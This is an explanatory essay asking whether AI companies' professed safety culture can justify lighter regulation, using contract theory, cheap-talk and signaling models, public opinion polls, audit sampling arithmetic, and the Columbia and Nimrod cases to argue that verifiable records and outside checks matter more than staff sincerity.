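# Can Regulators and the Public Rely on an AI Company's Safety Culture?

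## What does it mean to trust an AI company for its culture?

Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation's people treat danger when no rule decides the matter. The phrase became common after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant and later spread to aviation and medicine. People now also use it in arguments about the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many people at these companies think such systems could one day help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control, and some took their jobs because of these risks.

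In policy debates, some people argue that governments should impose fewer outside controls on an AI company if its staff believe AI is dangerous. They reason that people who fear an accident take precautions without orders, that these staff know the technology better than any official does, and that outside controls take time and money. Critics reply that nobody outside the company can check what its staff believe, whereas a test or an audit leaves a record.

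People who say an AI company can be trusted for its culture tend to shift between a weak version of the claim and a strong one. The weak version, which hardly anyone disputes, is that culture matters and a firm with a bad one will be unsafe whatever its procedures. The strong version is that a good culture can replace outside control. This is the disputed version, and evidence for the weak one does not settle it.

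### Culture, controls and frameworks

Safety culture shows in the small things people do without a document requiring them. For example, the day before a launch, an engineer finds an odd result in a test that nobody asked her to run. She reports it because that is what people at the company do, and her manager thanks her and looks into it.

Risk culture, a narrower term from finance, covers how people take risks, discuss them and challenge one another about them. In a bank, it determines what happens to a junior analyst who tells the trading desk that its position is too large. The European Union has adopted the term in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the code's examples: companies should regularly tell employees about the whistleblower policy, let them challenge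 decisions about serious risks, and not retaliate against those who report concerns to the authorities.

A formal control is a prescribed step, such as a test, a sign-off or an audit, with a named person responsible and a record that the person took it. For example, a company might require its head of security to sign a form before a release can go ahead. The form is kept on file, so an inspector can ask for it years later.

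A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models and adding safeguards at risk thresholds set in advance. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under a similar plan for floods, a town might close its gates when the water reaches four metres and clear the low streets at five. The council chooses those heights before a flood because it is hard to choose well during one.

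In an AI company's framework, the model's abilities take the place of the river. Under the EU code, as CSET describes it, the company first lists the harms its model might cause. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. For each harm, the company sets measurable levels of ability in advance that would call for more caution. One such level might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. The company then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the estimate with its criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It should release the model only when every risk is acceptable.

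The company itself decides what level of risk is acceptable. Setting that level early only stops the company from accepting more risk when a launch date is close. Most firms had not done even that when the code appeared. CSET reported in July 2025 that recent assessments had found almost no company with a defined threshold for acceptable risk.

Large companies often divide the work of managing risk according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. Operating teams, here the people who train and release the AI model, own the risks they create. Risk oversight staff set the methods, monitor the operating teams and object when necessary. Internal audit reports to the board rather than to managers, and checks whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. Suppose the operating team tests whether an AI model can help someone make bioweapons and finds that it offers little help.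 A risk officer asks whether the team tried hard enough, and a year later an auditor checks the file to see whether anyone answered the risk officer. The same company pays all three groups, so the three lines model is a way for a firm to check itself and does not provide an outside check.

### Where the rules run out

The best case for culture starts with the judgement that staff have to use at nearly every step of that process. They must decide how hard to push a model before concluding that it cannot do something, and an afternoon of half-hearted attempts can end in the same one-line finding as a month of expert effort. They must also decide whether a strange result is noise or a warning, and whether a safeguard that fails once in two hundred tries counts as working. Staff make such decisions all the time in chat messages and short meetings, and a regulator will never hear about most of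 them. Officials can hardly require staff to be curious about the results of the tests they mandate. The people who write rules also have to work from the hazards they know, while developers keep running into new ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might examine the leading AI companies, borrows a scale of organisational cultures from safety engineering research on older industries. The scale runs from "pathological" organisations, marked by blame and denial, through "reactive", "bureaucratic" and "proactive" ones, to "generative" ones at the top. A firm that has all its procedures in order and not much else would presumably land near the middle. The paper therefore advises auditors to ask whether people look for hidden faults before they cause an incident, as well as whether safety policies exist.

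This is a good argument, and it makes the weak version of the claim very hard to reject, but it gives much less support to the strong version. The same paper lists independent verification as part of a rigorous safety culture. In nuclear power or aviation, a company that asked for fewer outside checks on the grounds that its people cared about safety would be showing a defect in its culture. The industries used as models here are also among the most heavily regulated in the world, and it is hard to say whether their good habits or the inspectors came first.

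A defender of the strong version could answer that AI is different because the science of testing it is so young. A rule written today might lock in a bad test, and a firm with sound judgement would do better without that rule. This argument has some merit, but it is a reason to write rules carefully, or later, and it applies to every developer, whatever the staff believe.

### Four things that go by the name of culture

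The question is hard partly because "culture" can mean what staff believe, what they say, what they do under pressure, or how good they are at the work. The political claim is that a company will be safe because its staff believe in safety, but this follows only if they also say what they believe, act on it under pressure, and do the work well.

Sincerity, in this debate, means actually holding the concern about AI risk that one professes. Even if everyone at a company is sincere, familiarity with the risk can make them less cautious without changing their beliefs. A technician in a high-containment laboratory knows exactly what the virus in the freezer does to people, but she may still put off changing a filter at the end of a long night because the last fifty late changes did no harm.

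What companies say is easier to study, because they publish it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies. The assessors gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 50% for its stated commitment to reducing risk, citing its statement that "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models", which any company could write. On risk culture, where the assessors looked for actual practices, 8 of the 12 scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA, a chipmaker whose chief executive has often played down talk of AI doom, got the top mark of 75% for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams to pick up early warning signs. Anthropic, the firm most closely associated with worry about AI catastrophe, got 50% for a commitment to compulsory periodic training in information security. These scores are based on documents,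 which may omit or overstate what a firm does. Still, they suggest that professed fear of AI doesn't reliably produce risk-conscious routines.

Conduct under pressure is what people do when taking a precaution means missing a launch date or losing a contract or a friendship at work. Without that pressure, a careful company and a careless one can look much the same, so years of good behaviour may be weak evidence of care if the company had nothing to lose by behaving well.

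Competence is the sense of trust that the political claim most often leaves out. People at NASA in 2003 knew that spaceflight was dangerous. Yet when a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, managers treated the damage as something to repair after the flight, and engineers who wanted pictures of the wing did not get them. Seven astronauts died on re-entry. More fear of accidents in general would not obviously have helped, because the managers misread particular evidence and did not listen to the people who read it better. An AI company with hundreds of frightened employees could likewise design worse tests than one with unworried but methodical engineers.

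### The public's trust and the regulator's

Members of the public cannot inspect any of this, so they rely on a company's reputation, their experience of its products, and intermediaries such as journalists, scientists and officials. Pollsters repeatedly asked them about AI companies in 2026, and the answers were unfavorable.

The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours tighter regulation, asked the most direct question about self-policing. For its *AI Toplines* (2026), 1,007 likely voters answered an online survey on 10 and 11 June. They first read that some officials and industry leaders think AI companies understand the technology best and should lead on safety standards, while others want a stronger role for government because the risks could affect the public and national security. Asked which approach they preferred, 24% chose company-led standards, with "the companies themselves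 evaluating whether they are meeting those standards", 62% chose government-led standards, and 14% were not sure. Support for company-led standards was almost the same among Democrats (23%) and Republicans (25%).

A week later, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. The government was chosen by 49%, and 15% chose the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators". Another 35% were unsure.

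Verasight also polled something close to sincerity when it asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed. Nine percent of respondents chose the answer that the proposals mainly protect the public and that the companies are "genuinely trying to prevent harm from AI", while 43% thought the proposals mainly benefit the companies. Asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether a model was safe, 14% said Anthropic, 30% said the government, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. That last figure may be the most important one for Anthropic, which has built its name on caution, because a reputation cannot do much to reassure people who have not heard of it.

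Anthropic's own survey (2026), which YouGov carried out in late 2025 with 51,993 people aged 16 and over, also found little trust in AI companies. It found that 15% trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 43% for independent experts. In the autumn, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% included independent experts while 21% included AI companies. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports the newest of these surveys, which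 polled 2,980 Americans in October. The survey did not ask about self-policing, but 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

Many Americans also distrust the government on AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 59% distrusted companies on AI and 67% distrusted the government's regulation of it. People who use AI daily are more willing to rely on the industry. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, which draws on an online survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, found that 29% of daily users would have a coalition of industry leaders monitor safety, compared with 18% of adults overall. No pollster asked about the claim in dispute, that a company with sincerely worried staff should face lighter rules. The polls show most clearly that people want someone knowledgeable to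 oversee the companies on the public's behalf.

A regulator is one such intermediary, and its trust has to meet a harder standard. An official who treats one company more gently than another must be able to defend the decision to legislators, the company's rivals and perhaps a judge. Suppose the regulator excuses one developer from an outside test because its staff seem truly worried about AI, and a competitor asks for the same treatment. If the official refuses, she needs to show a difference between the two firms that the competitor's lawyers can examine, and her impression of the staff won't meet that requirement. If she agrees, the exemption soon covers every firm, including those whose staff are not worried at all. The decision also has to remain sound as the company changes. Founders leave, investors change, and a company can double its workforce in a year, so the people whose attitudes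 earned the exemption may be a minority by the time those attitudes matter.

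## Why can outsiders not check whether staff are sincere?

The official who is tempted to excuse the first developer may be right about its staff, but she has no way to pass her certainty on to anyone who has not met them. This is the main objection to trusting a company for its culture, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The company asks for lighter rules because its staff are sincerely worried about AI.
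2. A regulator should relax a rule only for reasons that other people can check.
3. Outsiders cannot observe what the staff believe. They have only what the staff say and do.
4. A company whose staff are not worried has good reason to say the same things, and to do many of the same things.
5. Sincerity therefore cannot justify lighter rules. A test or an audit might, because it leaves a record.

Someone can accept every step of this argument without accusing anybody of lying, since the conclusion would hold even if every employee of every AI company were sincere. The argument depends mostly on the claim that an unworried company can copy a worried one. If it couldn't, outsiders could judge sincerity from what a company says and does. Economists have studied this kind of copying since the 1970s, mostly in relation to used cars, job applicants and diamonds, and their answers apply fairly well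 here. Companies add a complication because they have no single mind. A company may have thousands of staff, and the few who decide on a launch may worry less than the rest.

### What insiders know and what a court can establish

Economists who study contracts distinguish between facts that the parties can observe and facts that they can verify. A fact is verifiable if someone can prove it to an outside party such as a regulator or a court. Insiders often know things that they cannot prove in this way. A head chef, for example, may know that her deputy has stopped tasting the sauces but be unable to prove it at an employment tribunal. Engert (2015) describes the field's usual assumption that courts cannot enforce a contract that depends on a fact they cannot verify, even if both parties can observe it.

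The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper on that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains why a contract may fail to reward the right action. The person paying may not see the action. Even if she does, she may be unable to describe it fully in advance or to prove to a court what happened. Careful testing of an AI model faces all three problems. Colleagues know whether a team really tried to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, but outsiders may not see this, a rule can hardly define "really tried", and a judge could not easily establish what the team did two years later.

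In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Oliver Hart explained that American contracts with private prison companies have detailed terms on food, hygiene, health care and education, but large gaps over the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can save money without breaking the contract by hiring cheap, unqualified guards who respond badly to violence. Similarly, an AI company could run every test that the law requires but give the work to people with little skill at it.

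Sincerity can in principle be proved. Juries use emails, witnesses and conduct to decide whether a killing was deliberate or a seller meant to deceive. But a jury usually judges particular past acts by particular defendants, after both sides have fought over the evidence. A regulator who relaxes a rule has to predict what thousands of employees will do about risks that have not come up yet. An investigator with a company's emails could perhaps show that one executive lied about being worried, but it would be much harder to show that a whole workforce is worried and will stay that way.

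Hart describes a scheme by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that, in theory, gets around this problem by drawing out a fact that two parties know but no court can check. Suppose the manager of a coal mine says that each ton costs her $50 to produce, and the power plant she supplies knows that the true figure is $40. The plant can challenge her, and she must then pay a large fine and is offered $45 a ton. If she sells at that price, she shows that her $50 figure was false, because at that cost she would be selling at a loss, and the plant receives the amount of the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine of its own. Because she can foresee this, she tells the truth at the start.

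Engert notes that critics use such schemes to challenge the idea that facts can be observable but not verifiable. Hart knew of no real contract that contained one, and he came to think that people are not rational enough for such schemes. They are also hard to apply to sincerity, because they need a test like the $45 offer, which a liar would accept and an honest person would refuse, and it is hard to think of an equivalent test for worry about AI.

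### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true, such as "We take safety seriously." The classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), models a sender with private information and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, if the two want different things, the sender never reports the exact truth, only a range that contains it. He can convey more when their preferences are closer.

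Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator, who thinks every score is equally likely, wants safeguards exactly as strict as the score, and the company wants them 10 points looser. If she believed exact numbers, the company would understate its score by 10 points. She would learn to add them back, and the company would then understate it further. The company can credibly send at most two vague messages, "below 70" and "above 70", and she responds by setting strictness at the midpoint of each range, 35 or 85. A company whose model scores exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both. Companies with lower scores therefore prefer to say "below" and those with higher scores prefer to say "above", so both messages are honest. If the company wanted safeguards 25 points looser, she could learn nothing from its messages.

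According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the parties' interests coincide, and nothing when they are directly opposed. A claim of sincerity is close to the second case if lighter rules depend on it. Worried and unworried companies would both like lighter rules, so both will make the claim if that is enough to get them. Economists call such talk "babbling", because the receiver does best to ignore it.

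### Claims that someone can check

Claims that the listener can check are different. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) compares a diamond seller who states the weight of a stone with a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A buyer can weigh the diamond, but nobody can easily check the doctor's boast, partly because it is unclear what "best" means.

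Grossman showed that if buyers can check claims and sellers cannot lie, buyers can learn even from a seller's silence. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples and the seller knows how many are inside. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples in the box therefore discloses the exact number.

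Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, such as a regulated firm choosing what data to show its regulator. The regulator's best policy is to assume that anything missing is very unfavourable, and the firm's best response is to disclose everything. This works only if she can detect that something is missing. Milgrom points out that she must, in effect, be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) add that disclosure must be free and that everyone must know the firm has the information.

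These conditions are hard to meet in AI. A regulator often won't know which tests a company ran, so she cannot tell whether a result was withheld or the test never took place. She also has limited time. Milgrom found that when a listener can absorb only some of the data, the seller reports the most favourable items. If a company runs 200 tests and the regulator will read only ten, the company can choose the best ten without lying, and a wary regulator can infer only that the other 190 look no better.

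Outsiders cannot check whether staff are sincere because even a company that is worried about safety has no way to prove it. They therefore cannot get proof by treating silence as bad news. That approach does work for related facts that the company can prove, such as the size of its safety team or the date on which a test result delayed a launch. Other claims fall in between because they can be faked, but only with effort or at the risk of punishment. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats free lying and impossible lying as the two ends of a continuum. A law against misleading regulators can punish some lies, but prosecutors would have trouble proving that "we are deeply concerned" was false.

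Grossman also suggested that sellers offer guarantees when nobody can check quality. A buyer cannot judge how well a factory built a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the maker can offer a guarantee against breakdowns. An AI company could likewise promise to pay for any harm its models cause. That might work for ordinary harms, but a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and compensation would not help people killed in an engineered epidemic.

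### Acts that cost something

A company can also try to show its sincerity by doing something expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when this works, using job applicants whose ability an employer cannot see. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and a given amount of education costs the better workers half as much in money and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with an amount of education that would cost a weaker worker 1.5, and pays 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't get the education. A better worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so she does, and the employer can tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful in this model and serves only as a costly signal, which is an act that is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality in question.

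An expensive sacrifice does not by itself show that a company is sincere. Spence pointed out that if education were equally burdensome for more and less productive workers, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Likewise, an AI company that gives up a large contract shows that it can afford to, and a rich company can afford more than a poor one whether or not anyone there is worried about safety. The sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if it hurts a sincere company less than an insincere one, for example because the sincere company's leaders would have hated doing the work.

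The more a government offers in return for signs of sincerity, the more expensive those signs have to be before it can learn anything from them. In the education example, the weaker worker stays away because enrolling would cost him 1.5, which is more than the extra pay. If the extra pay were 3, he would enrol too. Similarly, if lighter rules were worth $5 billion to a company, it would be willing to spend $1 billion on looking worried even if it wasn't.

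### How far should a profession of concern move an outsider?

Professing concern about AI is weaker evidence of sincerity than an act that requires sacrifice, because insincere companies also profess concern to improve their image. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half are sincere. All 100 sincere companies profess concern, and so do 95 of the insincere ones. An outsider who hears a company profess concern can therefore raise their estimate that it is sincere from 50% to only about 51% (100 out of 195).

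Suppose 80% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones perform an act that requires sacrifice. Among 200 companies, half of them sincere, 100 would perform it and 80 of those would be sincere, so the act alone raises the estimated probability that a company is sincere from 50% to 80%. The strength of any evidence depends on how much more often sincere companies produce it than insincere ones. Sincere companies are four times as likely to perform this act, but only about 1.05 times as likely to say they care about safety.

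Regulators care about sincerity mainly because they want to predict what a company will do. Suppose a company has promised to delay a launch if a test goes badly, and keeping the promise will be expensive. Suppose also that sincere companies keep such promises 60% of the time and insincere ones 20%.

| What the outsider knows | Chance that the company is sincere | Chance that it keeps the promise |
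|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 50% | 40% |
| It professes concern | 51% | 40.5% |
| It performed the costly act | 80% | 52% |
| It is certainly sincere | 100% | 60% |

When staff profess their sincerity, the regulator's forecast improves by half a percentage point. It improves much more when they give something up to show it, but even a machine that could read minds would only get the regulator to 60%. This is because sincere people can still misread test results, and their bosses can overrule them or a new management team can replace them. They may also convince themselves that a careful company has to launch first so that a careless one doesn't.

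The forecast depends on these assumptions. If only half of insincere companies professed concern, a company's professed concern would raise the estimate of its sincerity to 67% and the forecast to about 47%. Someone who thinks that sincere companies nearly always keep their promises would set the 60% ceiling higher. A regulator could also penalize broken promises. If a rule with inspections and fines raised the rates at which sincere and insincere companies keep their promises by 25 points, to 85% and 45%, the forecast would be 65% without her knowing which companies were sincere. Whether real rules have that large an effect is an empirical question, but they can influence both kinds of company.

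### When a critic grants the sincerity

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with new proposals for regulating AI. The technology investor Gavin Baker, a prominent critic of Anthropic, replied on X the next day. Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) reports that Baker conceded Amodei was surely sincere but still objected that the moves "would be good for his business over the long-term". Fortune (2026) had reported in August that Amodei wrote a lengthy defence of Anthropic's approach to regulation and its talk of AI's risks after Baker commented on the company in a podcast.

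Baker mainly objected to the concentration of power, writing, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Knowing that those few mean well would do little to ease that worry. Others objected to the commercial effects of a slowdown. According to Olson, Trump adviser David Sacks and venture capitalist Bill Gurley had both pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead, even if all of them had proposed it out of fear.

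The business benefit also makes the proposal weaker evidence of what Amodei believes, because a cynical chief executive, as well as a sincere one, might ask for rules if he expected them to hold back his rivals. But the benefit is not evidence of insincerity either. A person can believe a policy is right and also gain from it, and critics can describe almost any proposal that doesn't ruin a company as good for its business.

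The same difficulty arises when an executive changes his public position. Amodei had warned of a bloodbath in white-collar jobs, but by May 2026 he was drawing on more optimistic economic ideas. Fortune (2026) suggested that either new evidence had changed his view or the old message had become too damaging socially and politically. Both explanations fit his public statements, and a reader has no obvious way to choose between them.

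### Track records, sacrifices and weak evidence

Defenders of trust can reply that people often rely on others without being able to check their sincerity. A patient, for example, may choose a surgeon because her earlier patients did well. Spence left reputation out of his model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. AI companies, however, deal with the same governments and customers year after year, so they have a reason to earn their trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a state with powerful AI could reassure its rivals, notes that an adversary may more readily believe a state with a record of restraint.

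This is a strong reply, but it bases trust on a record rather than on sincerity. The patient relies on the surgeon's results, which other people can check, and a regulator can rely on a company's record in the same way. That record is useful only if the company's promises are definite enough to keep or break. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) shows how much work it can take to test a vague promise. The companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any conduct would satisfy, so the researchers looked for a specific team that the company named and empowered. Outsiders can look that up, though a company may name a team and then ignore it.

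Even a record that outsiders can check is little evidence of sincerity if the company never had much to lose by behaving well. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the related problem that a state with a decisive advantage in AI might care less about how others treat it. Likewise, a company that was careful because it needed others' good opinion could become rich and powerful enough to stop needing it.

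Another reply is that AI companies and their leaders do make real sacrifices. In its work on costly signals in AI, CSET distinguished four kinds of cost. Leaders can tie their hands with a public commitment that would hurt them to break. They can sink money upfront into things like test facilities. They can take on later costs, such as continuing verification of their systems. Or they can spend upfront on something that may earn the money back, such as AI models that are easier to interpret.

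Commitments that tie a company's hands are the most common and perhaps the least convincing, because the company loses nothing by making them unless it breaks its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* reports a survey experiment in which the prospect of public disapproval made assurances more credible, but concludes that such commitments are probably not enough on their own. Test facilities are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that a company unworried about safety would also want good ones, if only to build a better product.

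Several actions by Anthropic and its leaders might count as costly signals. The leaders left OpenAI over safety, giving up an established company for an uncertain one. Anthropic's support for limits on AI chip exports to China brought it into conflict with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Amodei's warnings about job losses did the same with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, as Fortune reported. Powerful friends in the industry are useful, so a company that cared only about money might well have kept quiet.

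But each of these acts has another possible explanation. The founders' early gamble paid off, and by September 2026, according to Olson, Anthropic expected to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion. The risk they took then is weak evidence of what they would give up now. Export limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Warnings about job losses can also advertise how powerful the product is. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". It also reported that Anthropic, days after filing confidentially to go public in June, suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Those conditions are reasonable, because one company stopping alone might achieve little, but they also mean that Anthropic would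 give up little unless others agreed.

Together, these acts should raise an outsider's confidence in the company's sincerity more than a mission statement does, though probably less than the invented act in the table would. Employees who resign in protest or sign open letters may also make a sacrifice, but this is better evidence of their own sincerity than of their employer's. A company would give stronger evidence by holding back a finished model for months while its rivals sold theirs, or by giving an outside body the power to stop a launch. That power would also protect the public if the company turned out to be insincere.

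The last reply is that evidence can be useful even when it is hard to verify. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) criticises economists both for assuming that cheap talk is never credible and for assuming that it generally works. Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, is a similar idea from contract theory. An employer who cannot see how hard a manager works should base his pay on any measure that adds information about his effort, giving noisier measures less weight rather than ignoring them. But the employer needs measures that she can show to a court, so an official's private impression of a company's staff would not qualify, whereas a documented pattern of how managers treated warnings might.

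This reply answers the view that regulators should ignore culture altogether. It gives less support to a company that wants an exemption, because the strength of evidence an official needs depends on how she plans to use it. She can reasonably use a hunch about a company's staff to decide which firm to inspect first, since a wrong hunch would then only waste a visit. If she uses it to cancel the inspection, she may never find out that she was wrong.

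## What do formal controls prove, and what can paperwork hide?

An official who goes ahead with the inspection will spend most of it reading records. Suppose a company plans to release an AI model on 30 June. Its safety framework sets a threshold for biological weapons: the company must add safeguards before release if people with no biology training score above 50% on a set of laboratory planning tasks with the model's help. Staff who follow the framework leave records like these.

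| Date | What happens | What stays on file |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The board approves the 50% threshold | The framework, with its date and version number |
| 12 May | Testers run the trial, and the novices score 46% | The score, the raw answers, the version of the model and the hours spent |
| 14 May | A tester objects that the team used an early version of the model and had only two days | Her dissent and her manager's written reply |
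| 26 May | The team repeats the trial on the final version, and the novices score 53% | The second score, with the same details |
| 9 June | Engineers add a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, and test it | The filter's failure rate and the attacks they tried |
| 16 June | The outside team that should also attack the filter has no time until August, so the head of research lets the release go ahead without it | An exception, with her name, her reason and a deadline for the outside test |
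| 28 June | The head of safety approves the release | A signed form listing the documents he read |
| 30 June | The company releases the model | The date and version number |

These entries are useful because each one commits the company to a definite statement that other evidence could contradict, though none of them proves that anyone took care. An inspector can check them without judging anyone's sincerity. If the company had raised the threshold to 55% on 27 May, the day after the second trial, the dates alone would be reason to ask for an explanation. If the version number from that trial does not match the model on sale, the team tested the wrong model. In September the inspector can ask for the outside team's report and find out whether it exists.

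The tester's objection may be the best entry in the file. Staff rarely write down an argument with a manager to make the company look good, and this one led to a second trial with a worse result. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) advises auditors to expect a responsible company to have reports of safety failures it caught itself, and to treat their absence as a red flag. A thousand-page file that records no disagreement deserves the same suspicion.

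### Design, then operation

Auditors first test a control's design, meaning whether it would work if people carried it out exactly as written. They then test its operation, meaning whether people did carry it out. Design comes first because there is little point in checking whether staff consistently carried out a control that would not work anyway.

The signature on 28 June is a poorly designed control if the head of safety reports to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date, if he has no power to refuse, or if he receives the form an hour before the release. The evaluation behind it can also be flawed. Its 50% threshold may be too high, or its planning tasks may have little to do with making a weapon. An auditor who knows no biology could miss either flaw and give a clean report on a well-kept file.

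To test whether a control works in practice, an auditor can question staff, watch them work, read the records, or repeat the step herself. American auditing standards treat questions alone as insufficient evidence that a control works. Repeating the step is the most demanding check. For example, she might rerun part of the May trial with new volunteers and see whether the score comes out near 53%. If it comes out at 80%, the first team probably did not try very hard, which a signature would not show.

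Computing companies already use two types of report from outside auditors to check a supplier's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over several months. Careful customers ask for Type 2. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish let an outsider judge the design of their controls at most.

### How many records to check

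Over a year, staff at a large AI company may make thousands of small decisions that its rules cover, such as who gets access to an unreleased model or whether a change to a filter needs a new test. An auditor cannot check them all, but can check a random sample. Suppose staff skip a required step in 10% of these decisions. The chance that 20 randomly chosen decisions are all in order is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so an auditor who checks 20 has about an 88% chance of finding at least one skipped step. That chance is almost the same whether the company made a thousand such decisions or a hundred thousand.

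Twenty checks are much worse at finding rare lapses. If staff skip the step 1% of the time, the auditor has only an 18% chance of finding a case, and she would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance. Even if staff skipped the step in one decision out of seven, 20 checks would find no lapses about 5% of the time.

The arithmetic assumes that the auditor picks the decisions at random and recognises a skipped step when she sees one. If the company picks them, it can show her only the most favourable ones, as Milgrom's seller does. If forged or careless paperwork hides half of the skipped steps, her chance of finding at least one in 20 checks falls from 88% to 64%.

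An inspector does not need to sample the most important decisions. Even a company that releases a major model every month produces only twelve release files a year, and she could read all of them.

### What a false entry can cost

People usually risk more by making a false record than by falsely claiming to care about safety. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material can bring five years in prison, and falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation can bring 20. Suppose the head of safety signs a form stating that he has read the results of the second trial, the company sends the form to a regulator, and its computer logs show that he never opened the file. A prosecutor could show that the logs contradict the form, but she would still have to prove that he lied deliberately.

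When a company says it cares about something, it seldom makes a specific claim that a court can compare with the facts. In 2019 a US appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of the insurer Cigna, who said its code of ethics had misled them about how well it obeyed the law. The court considered the code's statements about integrity too general for investors to rely on. A court would probably take the same view of an AI company's announcement that it takes safety seriously.

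The legal threat has limits, because a false entry in an internal file may break no law until someone shows it to a regulator, an investor or an investigator. The threat can also discourage entries like the one from 14 May. If a written objection might turn up in court, the company's lawyers may advise staff to raise objections by phone.

A missing record can also be evidence if a rule required it. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it were missing. Workers had removed the panel at the factory, and Boeing could not produce a record of the removal, although its own procedures required one. Milgrom's regulator can infer bad news from silence only if she knows that something is missing, and she can know this when a rule requires the record.

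### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a detailed safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

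The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had protected nobody. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that competent work would have uncovered the fire risks and prevented the accident, according to extracts reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the result "was virtually worthless as a safety tool".

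*Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists similar faults in many other military safety cases: excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators, audits that looked only at process, and decorative "shelf-ware". Consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft wrote much of the paperwork. An AI company could easily repeat most of these faults. Its staff might assume that a new model is safe because the last five caused no disaster, and then write 200 pages to support that assumption.

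Nimrod is a strong warning against trusting paperwork, because the aircraft had a full safety file and still carried a fatal hazard. But it gives little reason to trust people's beliefs instead. The review blamed cynicism as well as incompetence and complacency, yet the belief that the aircraft was safe seems to have been sincere enough, and it spoiled the work on the safety case. A careful reader of the safety case could also have seen that the job was unfinished, since roughly 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when BAE Systems handed it over.

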